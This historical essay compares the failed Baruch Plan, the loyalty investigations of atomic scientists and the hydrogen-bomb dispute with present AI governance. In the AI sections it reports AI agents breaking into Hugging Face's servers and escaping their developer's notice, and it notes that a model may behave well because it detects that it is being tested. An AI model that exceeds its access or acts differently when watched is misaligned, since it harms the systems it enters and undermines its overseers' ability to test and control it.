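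Zaidi and Dafoe suggest several motives for the changes. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report, and he may have wanted to protect American business and limit the risk if the Soviet Union cheated. He also wanted a survey of uranium deposits to come first. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources while the United States gave up very little and could still pull out, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden American veto. Starting with raw materials was not entirely Baruch's idea, however, because the consultants had also made them the authority's first job.

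Gromyko's terms were just as one-sided. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within months and then trust each government to police itself. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, American leaders saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe because the US army was going home. They refused to give it up without adequate controls.

At the end of December the commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Truman (1947) called the vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal" in his letter accepting Baruch's resignation. The vote had little practical value because the plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The debate continued into 1948, long after anyone expected a result.

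### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They think both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda by mid-1946. If they are right, better advocacy might have removed one obstacle and still achieved nothing.

Stalin was probably the obstacle to international control that the scientists could have done least about. His bomb programme was well under way before the talks began. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, most of the documents concern the last three months of 1946, so they are better evidence of how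 the talks ended than of whether Stalin might have listened a year or two earlier.

American scientists could not lobby Stalin, and he did not have to worry about American opinion. Drueding finds that the public support the scientists won at home did not change the views of foreign leaders. Bohr's appeal in 1944 came at a better moment, before the United States had tested the bomb. But even if Churchill and Roosevelt had taken his advice, Stalin could have welcomed their approach and kept building a bomb.

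The scientists had a better chance of changing the American position than the Soviet one. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to let foreigners survey its territory and run its mines while the Americans kept their bombs and could make more. Even a Soviet leader much less suspicious than Stalin might have refused. The scientists could have pressed for a pause in bomb-making during the talks, which would have required the United States to give up little if it kept the bombs it already had. Instead, the navy set off two bombs at Bikini that July while the commission was meeting. In the polls of October 1947, most Americans were willing to stop making bombs for the sake of international control, which suggests that a pause might have been popular. A pause would also have tested Soviet intentions, even if Stalin had still turned the plan down.

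Baruch's changes get more blame than they deserve for the failure of international control. Acheson and Lilienthal disliked them, and his demand to remove the veto on sanctions gave the Soviet Union a respectable reason to refuse. But Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, which a Security Council veto could not remove. Baruch therefore spent much of the negotiation on a point that would have gained the United States almost nothing.

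However, the consultants' original version would probably have failed too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The Soviets could have made much the same objection to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which let the Americans keep making bombs for an unspecified time. With more allies around Truman, the scientists might have got a more tactful negotiator, but the basic offer would have been the same.

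Secrecy and spying did a different kind of damage. The Canadian spy case became public a month before the consultants finished, while they were asking Americans to share information. Acheson's committee thought the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year in a five-year programme. But Fuchs's spying had already given Stalin much of the information that the United States was offering in careful stages. The scientists were right that the secret would not last, but they did not know how much of it was already lost. If officials had known about Fuchs in 1946, they would more likely have ended the talks than improved the offer.

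The scientists also had a limited grasp of diplomacy. Drueding calls international control the goal they most wanted but "least understood how to pursue". They advised policy groups and lobbied the American public, but neither gave them a part in the negotiations. The consultants hoped researchers from many countries would build trust by working together in the authority's laboratories. Physicists had some experience of this before the war, but Stalin's government was unlikely to let its own experts mix freely with foreigners.

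A more modest proposal might have done better. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post on the episode, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a powerful monopoly. But the consultants had studied a more modest system based on inspection and concluded that it would not keep anyone safe. Their technical authority led them to the plan that required the most of governments. Advisers with a better sense of what Stalin might accept could have proposed a weaker system as a start, but they would have had to defend it against their own report.

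Stalin's wish for a bomb and the American wish to keep theirs seem the most important of these explanations, because either could have ended the talks even if everyone had behaved well. The scientists did shape the agenda, since a plan that Oppenheimer had largely written became the basis of official American policy, and it committed the United States to give up its monopoly eventually. But his authority covered what a control system needed to work, and did not extend to the two governments' disagreement about who should disarm first.

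### Plans for controlling AI

People have long looked to the Baruch Plan for lessons. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* appeared in 1972, when the United States was preparing for a second round of strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe drew lessons from the plan for AI and other powerful technologies. They found that radical proposals can become official policy when a technology is spectacular enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. But official support may be fragile or cynical, and technical experts need political skill because opponents will call them naive. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

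Researchers have since drawn lessons for AI from nuclear history, and Hatz reviewed 43 works that do so. Some propose restricting the supply of advanced chips, much as governments restrict bomb material. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the idea of international control from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants.

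Boudreaux and colleagues warn, based on the events of 1946, that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. If they are right, China would see an American proposal to freeze AI at its present level much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

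*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, draws another lesson: countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be in humanity's interest. It adds that the sovereignty they give up in arms control is largely symbolic. This second claim is hard to reconcile with the Baruch Plan, under which foreigners would have controlled Soviet uranium and run Soviet plants.

The slowdown that Kokotajlo and his colleagues proposed in July 2026 is less demanding. It would let several companies in several countries keep developing AI, slowly and in view of one another. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers a model learns in training. The consultants of 1946 similarly wanted to share scientific knowledge early and the design of the bomb last. Withholding only the weights would give less protection in AI. A country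 that knew how to make a bomb still had to build enormous plants, but a company with enough chips could use a rival's published methods to train a similar model.

American and Chinese leaders did discuss AI that autumn. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that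 no written statement from the talks included this.

The talks are at about the stage that Truman and his allies reached in November 1945, when they had agreed on an aim but had no plan for achieving it. One encouraging difference is that China took part in Shenzhen, while the Soviet Union had no part in the 1945 declaration. It is hard to tell how much AI researchers did to bring the talks about. They had asked for such talks for years, but both governments also had reason to worry after AI agents broke into real computer systems that summer.

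### What AI researchers can say about verification

The promise about military decisions is the kind of agreement the consultants of 1946 distrusted. An inspector can count missiles, but cannot easily tell whether an officer thought about an AI system's advice or approved it without reading it. If the two countries want to check each other's promises, they will need technical advice like Oppenheimer's.

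Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Developers need huge numbers of specialised chips to train the most capable models, only a few companies can make such chips, and the largest data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. AI researchers can estimate how much computing a site can do, and they have suggested ways to check what it is doing. In 2023, for example, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model's weights during training. Inspectors could compare these copies with the developer's account of the training run. They would also need a reliable record of who owned the chips, so that nobody could do forbidden training elsewhere.

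But AI researchers have found no rule as simple as letting only an international authority mine uranium. That rule was workable in principle because uranium had few other uses. Advanced chips already run a large part of the economy, and a company can use the same chips to train a dangerous model or a harmless one, so inspectors would again have to work out what the owner was doing with them. A treaty could ban training runs above a certain size, but researchers do not yet know what size is dangerous, and as methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach the same level of ability.

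AI also has no good substitute for denaturing. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can often undo this with a little more training. The experts of 1946 thought a country would need one to three years to build a plant and reverse the denaturing. A thief who already had the chips could start using a stolen model almost at once, so the world would not get a year's warning.

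The most serious gap is in testing. Oppenheimer's colleagues could measure whether a sample of plutonium was suitable for a bomb. AI researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities, but they may miss some, and a capable model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Two governments could therefore agree to release only safe models but lack a method they both trust for identifying them.

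Ding, whose work Hatz also reviews, studied American attempts to cooperate with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and great trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. The same problem is likely to arise with AI. American and Chinese researchers could begin with tests that reveal little about how a model works and with incident reports through the new channel. Verifying a slowdown would require much more access, which neither government has publicly offered.

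## Freedom to speak and the loyalty investigations

Oppenheimer helped design the plan for international control in 1946 because the government trusted him with its secrets. In 1954 it stopped trusting him, and he never advised it on nuclear weapons again. The government's power to withdraw its trust limited scientists' freedom to speak, another of the proposed conditions for influence. Very few American scientists went to prison for their politics after the war, but scientists saw many more of their colleagues lose a clearance or wait months for one.

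*'Oppenheimer', the bomb, and arms control, then and now* (Kimball, 2023) reports that when Franck brought his committee's report to Washington in June 1945, officials falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. The army then seized the report and classified it. Once scientists could speak publicly after the war, officials who disliked their opinions had to find another way to discourage them from speaking.

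### How clearances worked

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the FBI investigated the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who was going to see restricted data, and the AEC then decided whether to grant access. The AEC required a full check of everyone it employed, whatever their work. In March 1947 Truman ordered loyalty checks on all civilian employees of the federal government, including those with no access to secrets. At first a loyalty board needed reasonable grounds to believe that someone was disloyal, but from 1951 a reasonable doubt about their loyalty was enough. In April 1953 Eisenhower required each person's employment to be "clearly consistent" with national security, so a loyal employee could now lose a job over heavy drinking or an unsuitable friend.

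Most of the evidence was about the groups people had joined, the friends they had kept and the petitions they had signed. Drueding gives the example of John Mauchly, who co-designed ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. He lost his clearance in January 1950 because someone claimed to have seen his name on a petition for civilian control of atomic energy, a policy Congress had made law more than three years earlier.

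The accused often could not learn who had informed on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A-E Bill Recommitted* (1954), an issue of its newsletter, describes the case of John Peters, a Yale professor of medicine who advised the government on health research. Loyalty boards cleared him in 1949 and again in 1952. After a third hearing in 1953, he lost his post on the unsworn word of unnamed witnesses. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 1955, but only because the board had no power to reopen his case. The ruling did not settle whether the government could rely on such witnesses.

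Nobody could count on keeping a clearance either. Lloyd Berkner, a physicist who headed the organisation that ran Brookhaven National Laboratory, complained in 1954 that each review went back over a scientist's whole life, including indiscretions that had no bearing on security at the time.

The harm from losing a clearance depended on the scientist's job. John and Hildred Blewett, married physicists, waited seven months to start at Brookhaven. The AEC then refused to clear them but let them do unclassified research. A weapons designer or a government adviser would have had to stop work altogether, because the AEC controlled the whole field. Companies with military contracts needed cleared staff too, which left universities as the main alternative. The government could therefore punish scientists for their political opinions without forbidding them to express those opinions.

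### The removal of Daniel Melcher

The movement began to police itself before Truman's loyalty order. In the summer of 1946, while J. Parnell Thomas was telling the House about subversive activity at Oak Ridge, Higinbotham began to fear that accusations of communism could destroy the Federation. On 18 July he wrote to its administrative committee about FBI surveillance. He distanced himself from the politics of some of the groups he addressed and started watching his fellow scientists for signs of the communist party line.

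Daniel Melcher ran the National Committee on Atomic Information, the movement's main organisation for public education. Some people in the Federation thought his writings resembled communist propaganda, and early in July he protested that he was the victim of red-baiting. On 26 July, according to an informer's report in the FBI's files, someone from the movement told Attorney General Tom Clark that communists were trying to take over the organisation. Clark offered to check any names the scientists gave him. The FBI had blacked out the visitors' names in the report, but the historian Jessica Wang, who found it, assumes they were Higinbotham and his colleague Joseph Rush.

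The committee fired Melcher two days later and said it wanted someone better qualified and better known. Thirteen of its 14 staff resigned. Condon left Einstein's Emergency Committee on 5 August, assuring Einstein that he neither approved nor disapproved of the dismissal.

Drueding thinks the committee clearly fired Melcher over doubts about his loyalty, and the timing supports her. The Federation had some reason to be afraid, because Soviet agents were trying to get American atomic secrets, and an organisation with communists on its staff would have been an easy target for Thomas. But a resemblance between Melcher's articles and the party line was very weak evidence against him. The scientists lost nearly all of their public education staff trying to satisfy critics they were unlikely to satisfy. They also seem never to have given Clark any names, so they did more damage to their own organisation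 than the government had asked for.

### The Condon affair

Thomas had been suspicious of Condon ever since Condon helped stop the May–Johnson bill and then advised McMahon's committee. From November 1945 Condon ran the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. When the Republicans won the House a year later, Thomas became chairman of the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated suspected communists. In March 1947, according to Drueding, Thomas prompted two stories about Condon in the *Washington Times-Herald*. One claimed that a communist front had duped Condon into sponsoring a dinner. The other reported an inquiry into his loyalty because he belonged to the American-Soviet Science Society.

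On 1 March 1948 Thomas's subcommittee called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". It noted that the AEC had not yet cleared him, but the delay came from a backlog of cases. It also reported that he had associated with a person whom a confessed Soviet agent accused of spying. It had no evidence that Condon knew of or took part in any spying. The Commerce Department, which employed him, had cleared him in its own loyalty review a few days earlier.

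The Federation, the American Physical Society, the American Association for the Advancement of Science and Harvard's physics department all protested on Condon's behalf, and the Emergency Committee held a crowded dinner for him in New York. Truman refused to give Congress the government's loyalty files. The AEC granted the clearance on 15 July. Thomas's committee did not comment. The *Bulletin* complained that when someone turned out to be innocent, the committee never admitted it but dropped the case and left the person under suspicion.

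Condon remained under suspicion for years, even after Thomas had served a prison sentence for payroll fraud. In 1951 Condon became head of research at Corning Glass Works, which had military contracts, so he again needed a clearance. Officials reviewed his record another time and cleared him in 1954. When the news came out that October, the Secretary of the Navy suspended the clearance within days. Condon stopped seeking clearance, left Corning and returned to university teaching.

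During the affair, Condon went on criticising his accusers and, in 1953, served as president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. But he still lost two careers, even with the support of a US president and most of the country's scientific societies. A less famous physicist could easily have concluded that it was safer not to sign anything.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

In 1953 Oppenheimer was director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and an occasional consultant to the AEC. He had chaired its General Advisory Committee until 1952 and led it in advising against an urgent programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman rejected that advice. Oppenheimer had also moved in communist circles in California before the war, and his wife and brother had belonged to the Communist Party. The AEC knew about most of these ties when it cleared him in 1947.

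His wartime lies to security officers were more damaging. Early in 1943 his friend Haakon Chevalier, who taught French literature at Berkeley, mentioned that an engineer named George Eltenton could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to take part but told nobody for months. That August he warned security officers about Eltenton and claimed that an intermediary had approached three people on the project. He would not name Chevalier until Groves ordered him to in December. In 1954 he said he had invented the story of the three approaches "because I was an idiot."

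In November 1953 William Borden, a former senior congressional aide on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets while they investigated. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, had championed the hydrogen bomb and disliked Oppenheimer. In December he told Oppenheimer that he could resign or face a hearing. Oppenheimer chose the hearing. The AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent him 24 charges. Twenty-three concerned his communist associations and his conduct over Chevalier, and the last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged other scientists from working on it.

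Oppenheimer's hearing ran from 12 April to 6 May 1954 before a board of three men chaired by Gordon Gray, a university president. It was supposed to be an inquiry, but Roger Robb, the AEC's lawyer, conducted it like a prosecution. The board spent a week reading the FBI's file before the hearing began. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearance, so they could not see the file and had to leave the room when secret matters came up. The FBI was also tapping his telephone and reporting his conversations with his lawyers to Strauss.

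Bush, Conant, Fermi and Bethe testified for Oppenheimer. Edward Teller, the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb among physicists, testified against him. Teller said he believed Oppenheimer was loyal but had often found his actions confusing, and that he would rather see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". When Gray asked directly about clearance, Teller replied that, judging by Oppenheimer's actions since 1945, it would be wiser not to grant it. Those actions were mostly advice, so Teller was treating a disagreement about weapons as a reason to doubt Oppenheimer's reliability.

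The officials who ruled on Oppenheimer kept changing their reasons.

| Date | Who decided | Result | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | AEC | Cleared | Wartime service outweighed earlier associations |
| 27 May 1954 | Gray's board | 2–1 against clearance | Loyal, but careless of security rules, easily influenced, not always candid, and "disturbing" on the hydrogen bomb |
| 29 June 1954 | AEC | 4–1 against clearance | Untruthfulness and continued association with communists; his opinions on the hydrogen bomb set aside |
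| December 2022 | Energy Department, the AEC's successor | 1954 decision cancelled | Unfair procedure that broke the AEC's own rules |

Ward Evans, a chemist and the dissenter on Gray's board, pointed out that the AEC had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 on nearly the same facts. Henry Smyth, the dissenting AEC commissioner and the only physicist on the commission, found the evidence "singularly unimpressive" when set against 15 years of active life, as quoted in the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. Smyth called some of Oppenheimer's behaviour inexcusable. But he thought the only question that mattered was whether Oppenheimer would reveal secrets, and Oppenheimer had kept them for over ten years.

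### Was he punished for his advice?

The decision can be defended without reference to the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer ran the country's most secret laboratory and lied to its security officers about an attempt at espionage. An ordinary employee who did this would have lost his clearance at once. Oppenheimer also went on seeing Chevalier, most recently in Paris in December 1953. Groves, who had chosen him for Los Alamos and never regretted it, told the board that he would not clear him under the 1954 rules. Those rules were stricter than the ones in force in 1947, which partly answers Evans's dissent. Some historians also believe that Oppenheimer had belonged to a secret communist group in Berkeley and lied about that too, though his biographers Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin doubt that he ever joined the party. Soviet records do not support Borden's charge, and suggest that Soviet intelligence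 hoped to recruit Oppenheimer and failed.

The best reason to think that Oppenheimer was being punished is that the AEC did not need to hold a hearing. His consulting contract was due to end on 30 June 1954, the day after the commissioners voted. The physicist Isidor Rabi told the board that if the AEC did not want to consult Oppenheimer, it could simply not consult him. Letting the contract expire would have protected the secrets just as well, but it would not have discredited him. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm concluded that the AEC's leaders had wanted to discredit him. She cancelled the decision because the process was unfair, and did not rule on whether an honest board should have cleared him.

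Both arguments are partly right. Oppenheimer's lies were serious enough that a fair board might have refused him a clearance, and the commissioners could truthfully cite them. But officials had known about the lies for a decade and kept using him. If he had supported the hydrogen bomb, Strauss would probably have defended him, or at least let the contract run out. Other scientists had good reason to conclude that officials could forgive an old mistake for as long as they welcomed a scientist's advice.

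Oppenheimer kept his job in Princeton, where every permanent member of the institute signed a statement of support. He remained free to speak in public, but he said very little about nuclear policy after 1954.

### The effect on other scientists

Nobody has a reliable count of how many scientists the investigations harmed. Drueding writes that the authorities inconvenienced, attacked or fired thousands, which covers everything from a delayed start to a ruined career. Figures for the whole federal government are firmer. By a common estimate, officials screened more than five million employees between 1947 and 1956, of whom they dismissed about 2,700 and about 12,000 resigned. Those who left made up roughly 0.3 per cent of those screened, and most were not scientists. The United States also kept out foreign scientists. In 1954 it refused a visa to Paul Dirac, a Nobel laureate in physics who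 had planned to spend a year at Oppenheimer's institute. The Federation's newsletter cited a report that at least 50 foreign scientists had been refused visas in two years, and that the true number was probably many times higher.

Such counts leave out the scientists who avoided trouble by keeping quiet. Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) is the main study of them. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a review of the book, explains that scientific organisations gave up public campaigning and negotiated privately for limited aims. This seemed to soften the investigations at first, but Wang thinks the scientists lost their influence over policy as a result. When questioned, most scientists insisted on their own loyalty instead of challenging the system, which implied that the government was entitled to ask. Wang also found from the FBI's files that informants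 on the movement ranged from fellow scientists to cab drivers.

Drueding sees self-censorship in a May 1948 memo from four members of the Federation's educational branch. They proposed labelling every public statement as scientific fact, a matter of dispute or personal opinion, and attaching the organisation's name only to the facts. Fear may have prompted the proposal, but it was sensible anyway. The Emergency Committee's list of "facts" had mixed physics with politics, and critics had objected to that kind of claim since 1945, when there was no loyalty programme to fear.

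The investigations were only part of the reason that little of the movement remained by the time of the Oppenheimer hearing. By September 1946, six months before Truman's loyalty order, the Federation already owed $10,000, over 40 per cent of what it had spent since January. The talks on international control were making no progress, and once they failed the scientists could not agree on what to ask for. Some wanted a world government, some wanted to keep supporting the United Nations, and Urey was considering an alliance of countries against totalitarianism. The Emergency Committee stopped raising money in June 1948 because of this disagreement, although at least 15,000 Americans had supported it. Smith adds that many scientists went back to their laboratories, while others became government advisers and no longer needed a public campaign.

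The investigations help explain who was willing to speak afterwards. The scientists who advised the government on weapons in the 1950s knew the most about them, but could lose that work by opposing official policy too openly. Scientists with secure university posts and no need for a clearance were freer to speak. The State Department refused the chemist Linus Pauling a passport in 1952, but a few years later he became one of the best-known campaigners against nuclear testing.

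### OpenAI and its safety researchers

Most AI researchers need no clearance for their work, so they have more to fear from an employer than from the government. OpenAI used to make departing employees choose between their shares and their freedom to criticise the company. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press reported the terms, OpenAI backed down and let him keep the shares. Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people inside the company who wanted to publish research on risk.

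That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked AI companies to drop contracts that banned criticism about risk, set up an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and not retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline". The company's own hotline was of limited use to employees who wanted to warn people outside the company.

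The October 2026 dispute was about that kind of contact with outsiders. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had asked METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI systems, to investigate. Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The first reports said the company suspected them of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

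On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that working with outside organisations was part of their jobs, and that they feared the handling of the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to human inspection and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

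OpenAI answered that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not say what the information was. Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI considered the app unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the firings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that the company suspected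 a leak of model designs, which the researchers deny. It also reports that an OpenAI engineer had recently been arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had some reason to worry about security.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Disappearing messages would worry any security department, but many people in technology use them out of habit, and using them does not prove that anyone sent a secret. It would help to know whether OpenAI had fired employees for similar lapses when their work was less awkward for the company. The dismissals could discourage OpenAI's remaining safety staff even if the company's account is entirely accurate, because those staff do not know exactly which conversations with METR would get them fired.

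### An employer's power and a state's

The three researchers made their case to the public within about a week. OpenAI can dismiss researchers and sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but it cannot stop a rival from hiring them, refuse them a passport or send the FBI to question their neighbours. The AEC could shut a physicist out of an entire field, and Condon found that the government could still act against him after he moved to a private company.

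In another respect, the atomic scientists were better off than AI researchers at private companies. The AEC gave Oppenheimer written charges and a hearing, however unfair, and then published the transcript, which historians have since used to criticize the AEC. An American company can usually dismiss an employee without a hearing or a public explanation, and the constitutional right to free speech does not restrict private employers.

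AI researchers may also have the state on their side. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and missed signs of their escape. Employees who had seen such signs would be valuable witnesses. In 1948 Condon could hope for little from Congress except to be left alone. AI researchers' position could change if governments began to treat the most capable AI as a military secret, because researchers would then need clearances, as the atomic scientists did.

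### Whistleblower laws

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but "A Right to Warn" was about dangers that were still legal. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to act.

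The law's protection is narrow. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, finds that late amendments reduced how many people it covers. The final version covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a danger by chance would have to rely on other laws. It would probably cover safety researchers like the three OpenAI fired, but not for sharing information with METR, which is neither a government body nor their employer. It would not have protected Coxon's public posts either.

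The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in Congress, would protect employees across the country who report dangers from AI to the government or inside their company, and would stop employers from making them waive this protection. It had not passed by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to expand protections for whistleblowers. They described a senior safety executive whom OpenAI had fired that January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. They argued that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. California's law makes retaliation easier to prove for the employees it covers. Once they show that their report contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

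Even that protection may not last. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes Senate negotiators' plan to override state AI laws. If Congress revives that plan without protecting whistleblowers itself, AI researchers could gain a federal safety law but lose some of their freedom to report that a company is breaking it.

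## Unity and public disputes among experts

Unity, or public agreement among the leading experts, is another proposed condition for influence. The atomic scientists came close to it in the autumn of 1945, when hardly any physicist doubted that other countries could build the bomb. In the later disputes over the hydrogen bomb, nuclear tests and missile defence, there were famous physicists on both sides. When Teller testified against Oppenheimer in 1954, American physicists had been arguing about the hydrogen bomb for more than four years.

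Experts may disagree about facts, such as how much radioactive material a test releases, and better measurements can usually settle that. They may disagree about forecasts, such as whether the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. They may also disagree about values, since two people can expect the same chance of war and still differ on whether a country should own a weapon that would mostly kill civilians. A physicist knows far more than a senator about the facts and perhaps a little more about the forecasts, but has no special expertise on the values.

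Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of disagreement they are hearing, because a single piece of expert advice, such as "We should not build this", may combine a calculation, a guess about Stalin and a moral judgement. In a survey published in 2017, the psychologist Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues asked Americans why experts disagreed about 56 forecasts. People with little education tended to blame incompetence, and people who thought they knew the subject tended to blame bias. More educated people were more likely to think that the world was hard to predict.

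### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap and a designer can keep adding more, so the size of the explosion has no upper limit. Physicists had discussed the idea since 1942 and called it the Super, but hardly anyone was working on it when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. On 5 October Strauss, then one of the AEC's five commissioners, proposed an effort as large as the one that produced the first atomic bomb.

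According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez independently had the same idea. On 10 October they told Senator McMahon that the Soviets might already be ahead. They reasoned that a country unable to match the American supply of atomic bombs had every reason to try something bigger. A week later McMahon sent the AEC much the same warning. Teller wrote to his colleagues at Los Alamos that if the Russians had a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless".

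The AEC consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949). Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, and none would endorse a high-priority programme. They thought that an imaginative effort had "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years, although only a full test could show whether a design worked. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and their report also recommended studies of new plants for making bomb material and more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield.

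Six members, led by Conant and Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide", that American atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet one, and that by refusing to build it the country could set an example that might limit future wars. Fermi and Rabi used harsher language, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a more flexible policy of inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge would not need inspectors, because the Soviets could hardly finish such a bomb without a test, which the United States would very probably detect.

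Galison and Bernstein find gaps in both statements. If atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, Fermi and Rabi needed to explain why a Soviet refusal should change American policy. All eight had also accepted slow work on the Super since 1947 and turned against it just when others wanted to speed it up. On 21 October Oppenheimer had called it "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", but nine days later he signed the statement that nobody should ever produce it. Conant seems to have persuaded him to change his mind.

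The committee was also slightly less united than it looked. Glenn Seaborg, the absent member, had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of the country going ahead but could not conclude that it should not. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that in 1954 the AEC's lawyer questioned Oppenheimer about his claim of "surprising unanimity".

By the end of November the people advising Truman held at least five positions:

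| Who | What they recommended |
|---|---|
| Conant, Oppenheimer and four others on the committee | Renounce the Super unconditionally, and say so publicly |
| Fermi and Rabi | Renounce it, and invite other countries to make the same pledge |
| AEC commissioners Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth | Decide against it for now |
| AEC commissioner Dean | Approach Moscow secretly about arms control, and build it if that fails |
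| Teller, Lawrence, Strauss, McMahon and the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Build it as a matter of urgency |

They mostly agreed on the facts. In a memorandum that Lilienthal (1949) sent to Truman, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, all five commissioners accepted eleven technical premises but split three to two on what to do. They gave the same better-than-even odds as the advisory committee, and so did Strauss in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). New evidence resolved one of the doubts. The commissioners had feared that about ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere, but two weeks later Strauss reported studies that put the number at many hundreds.

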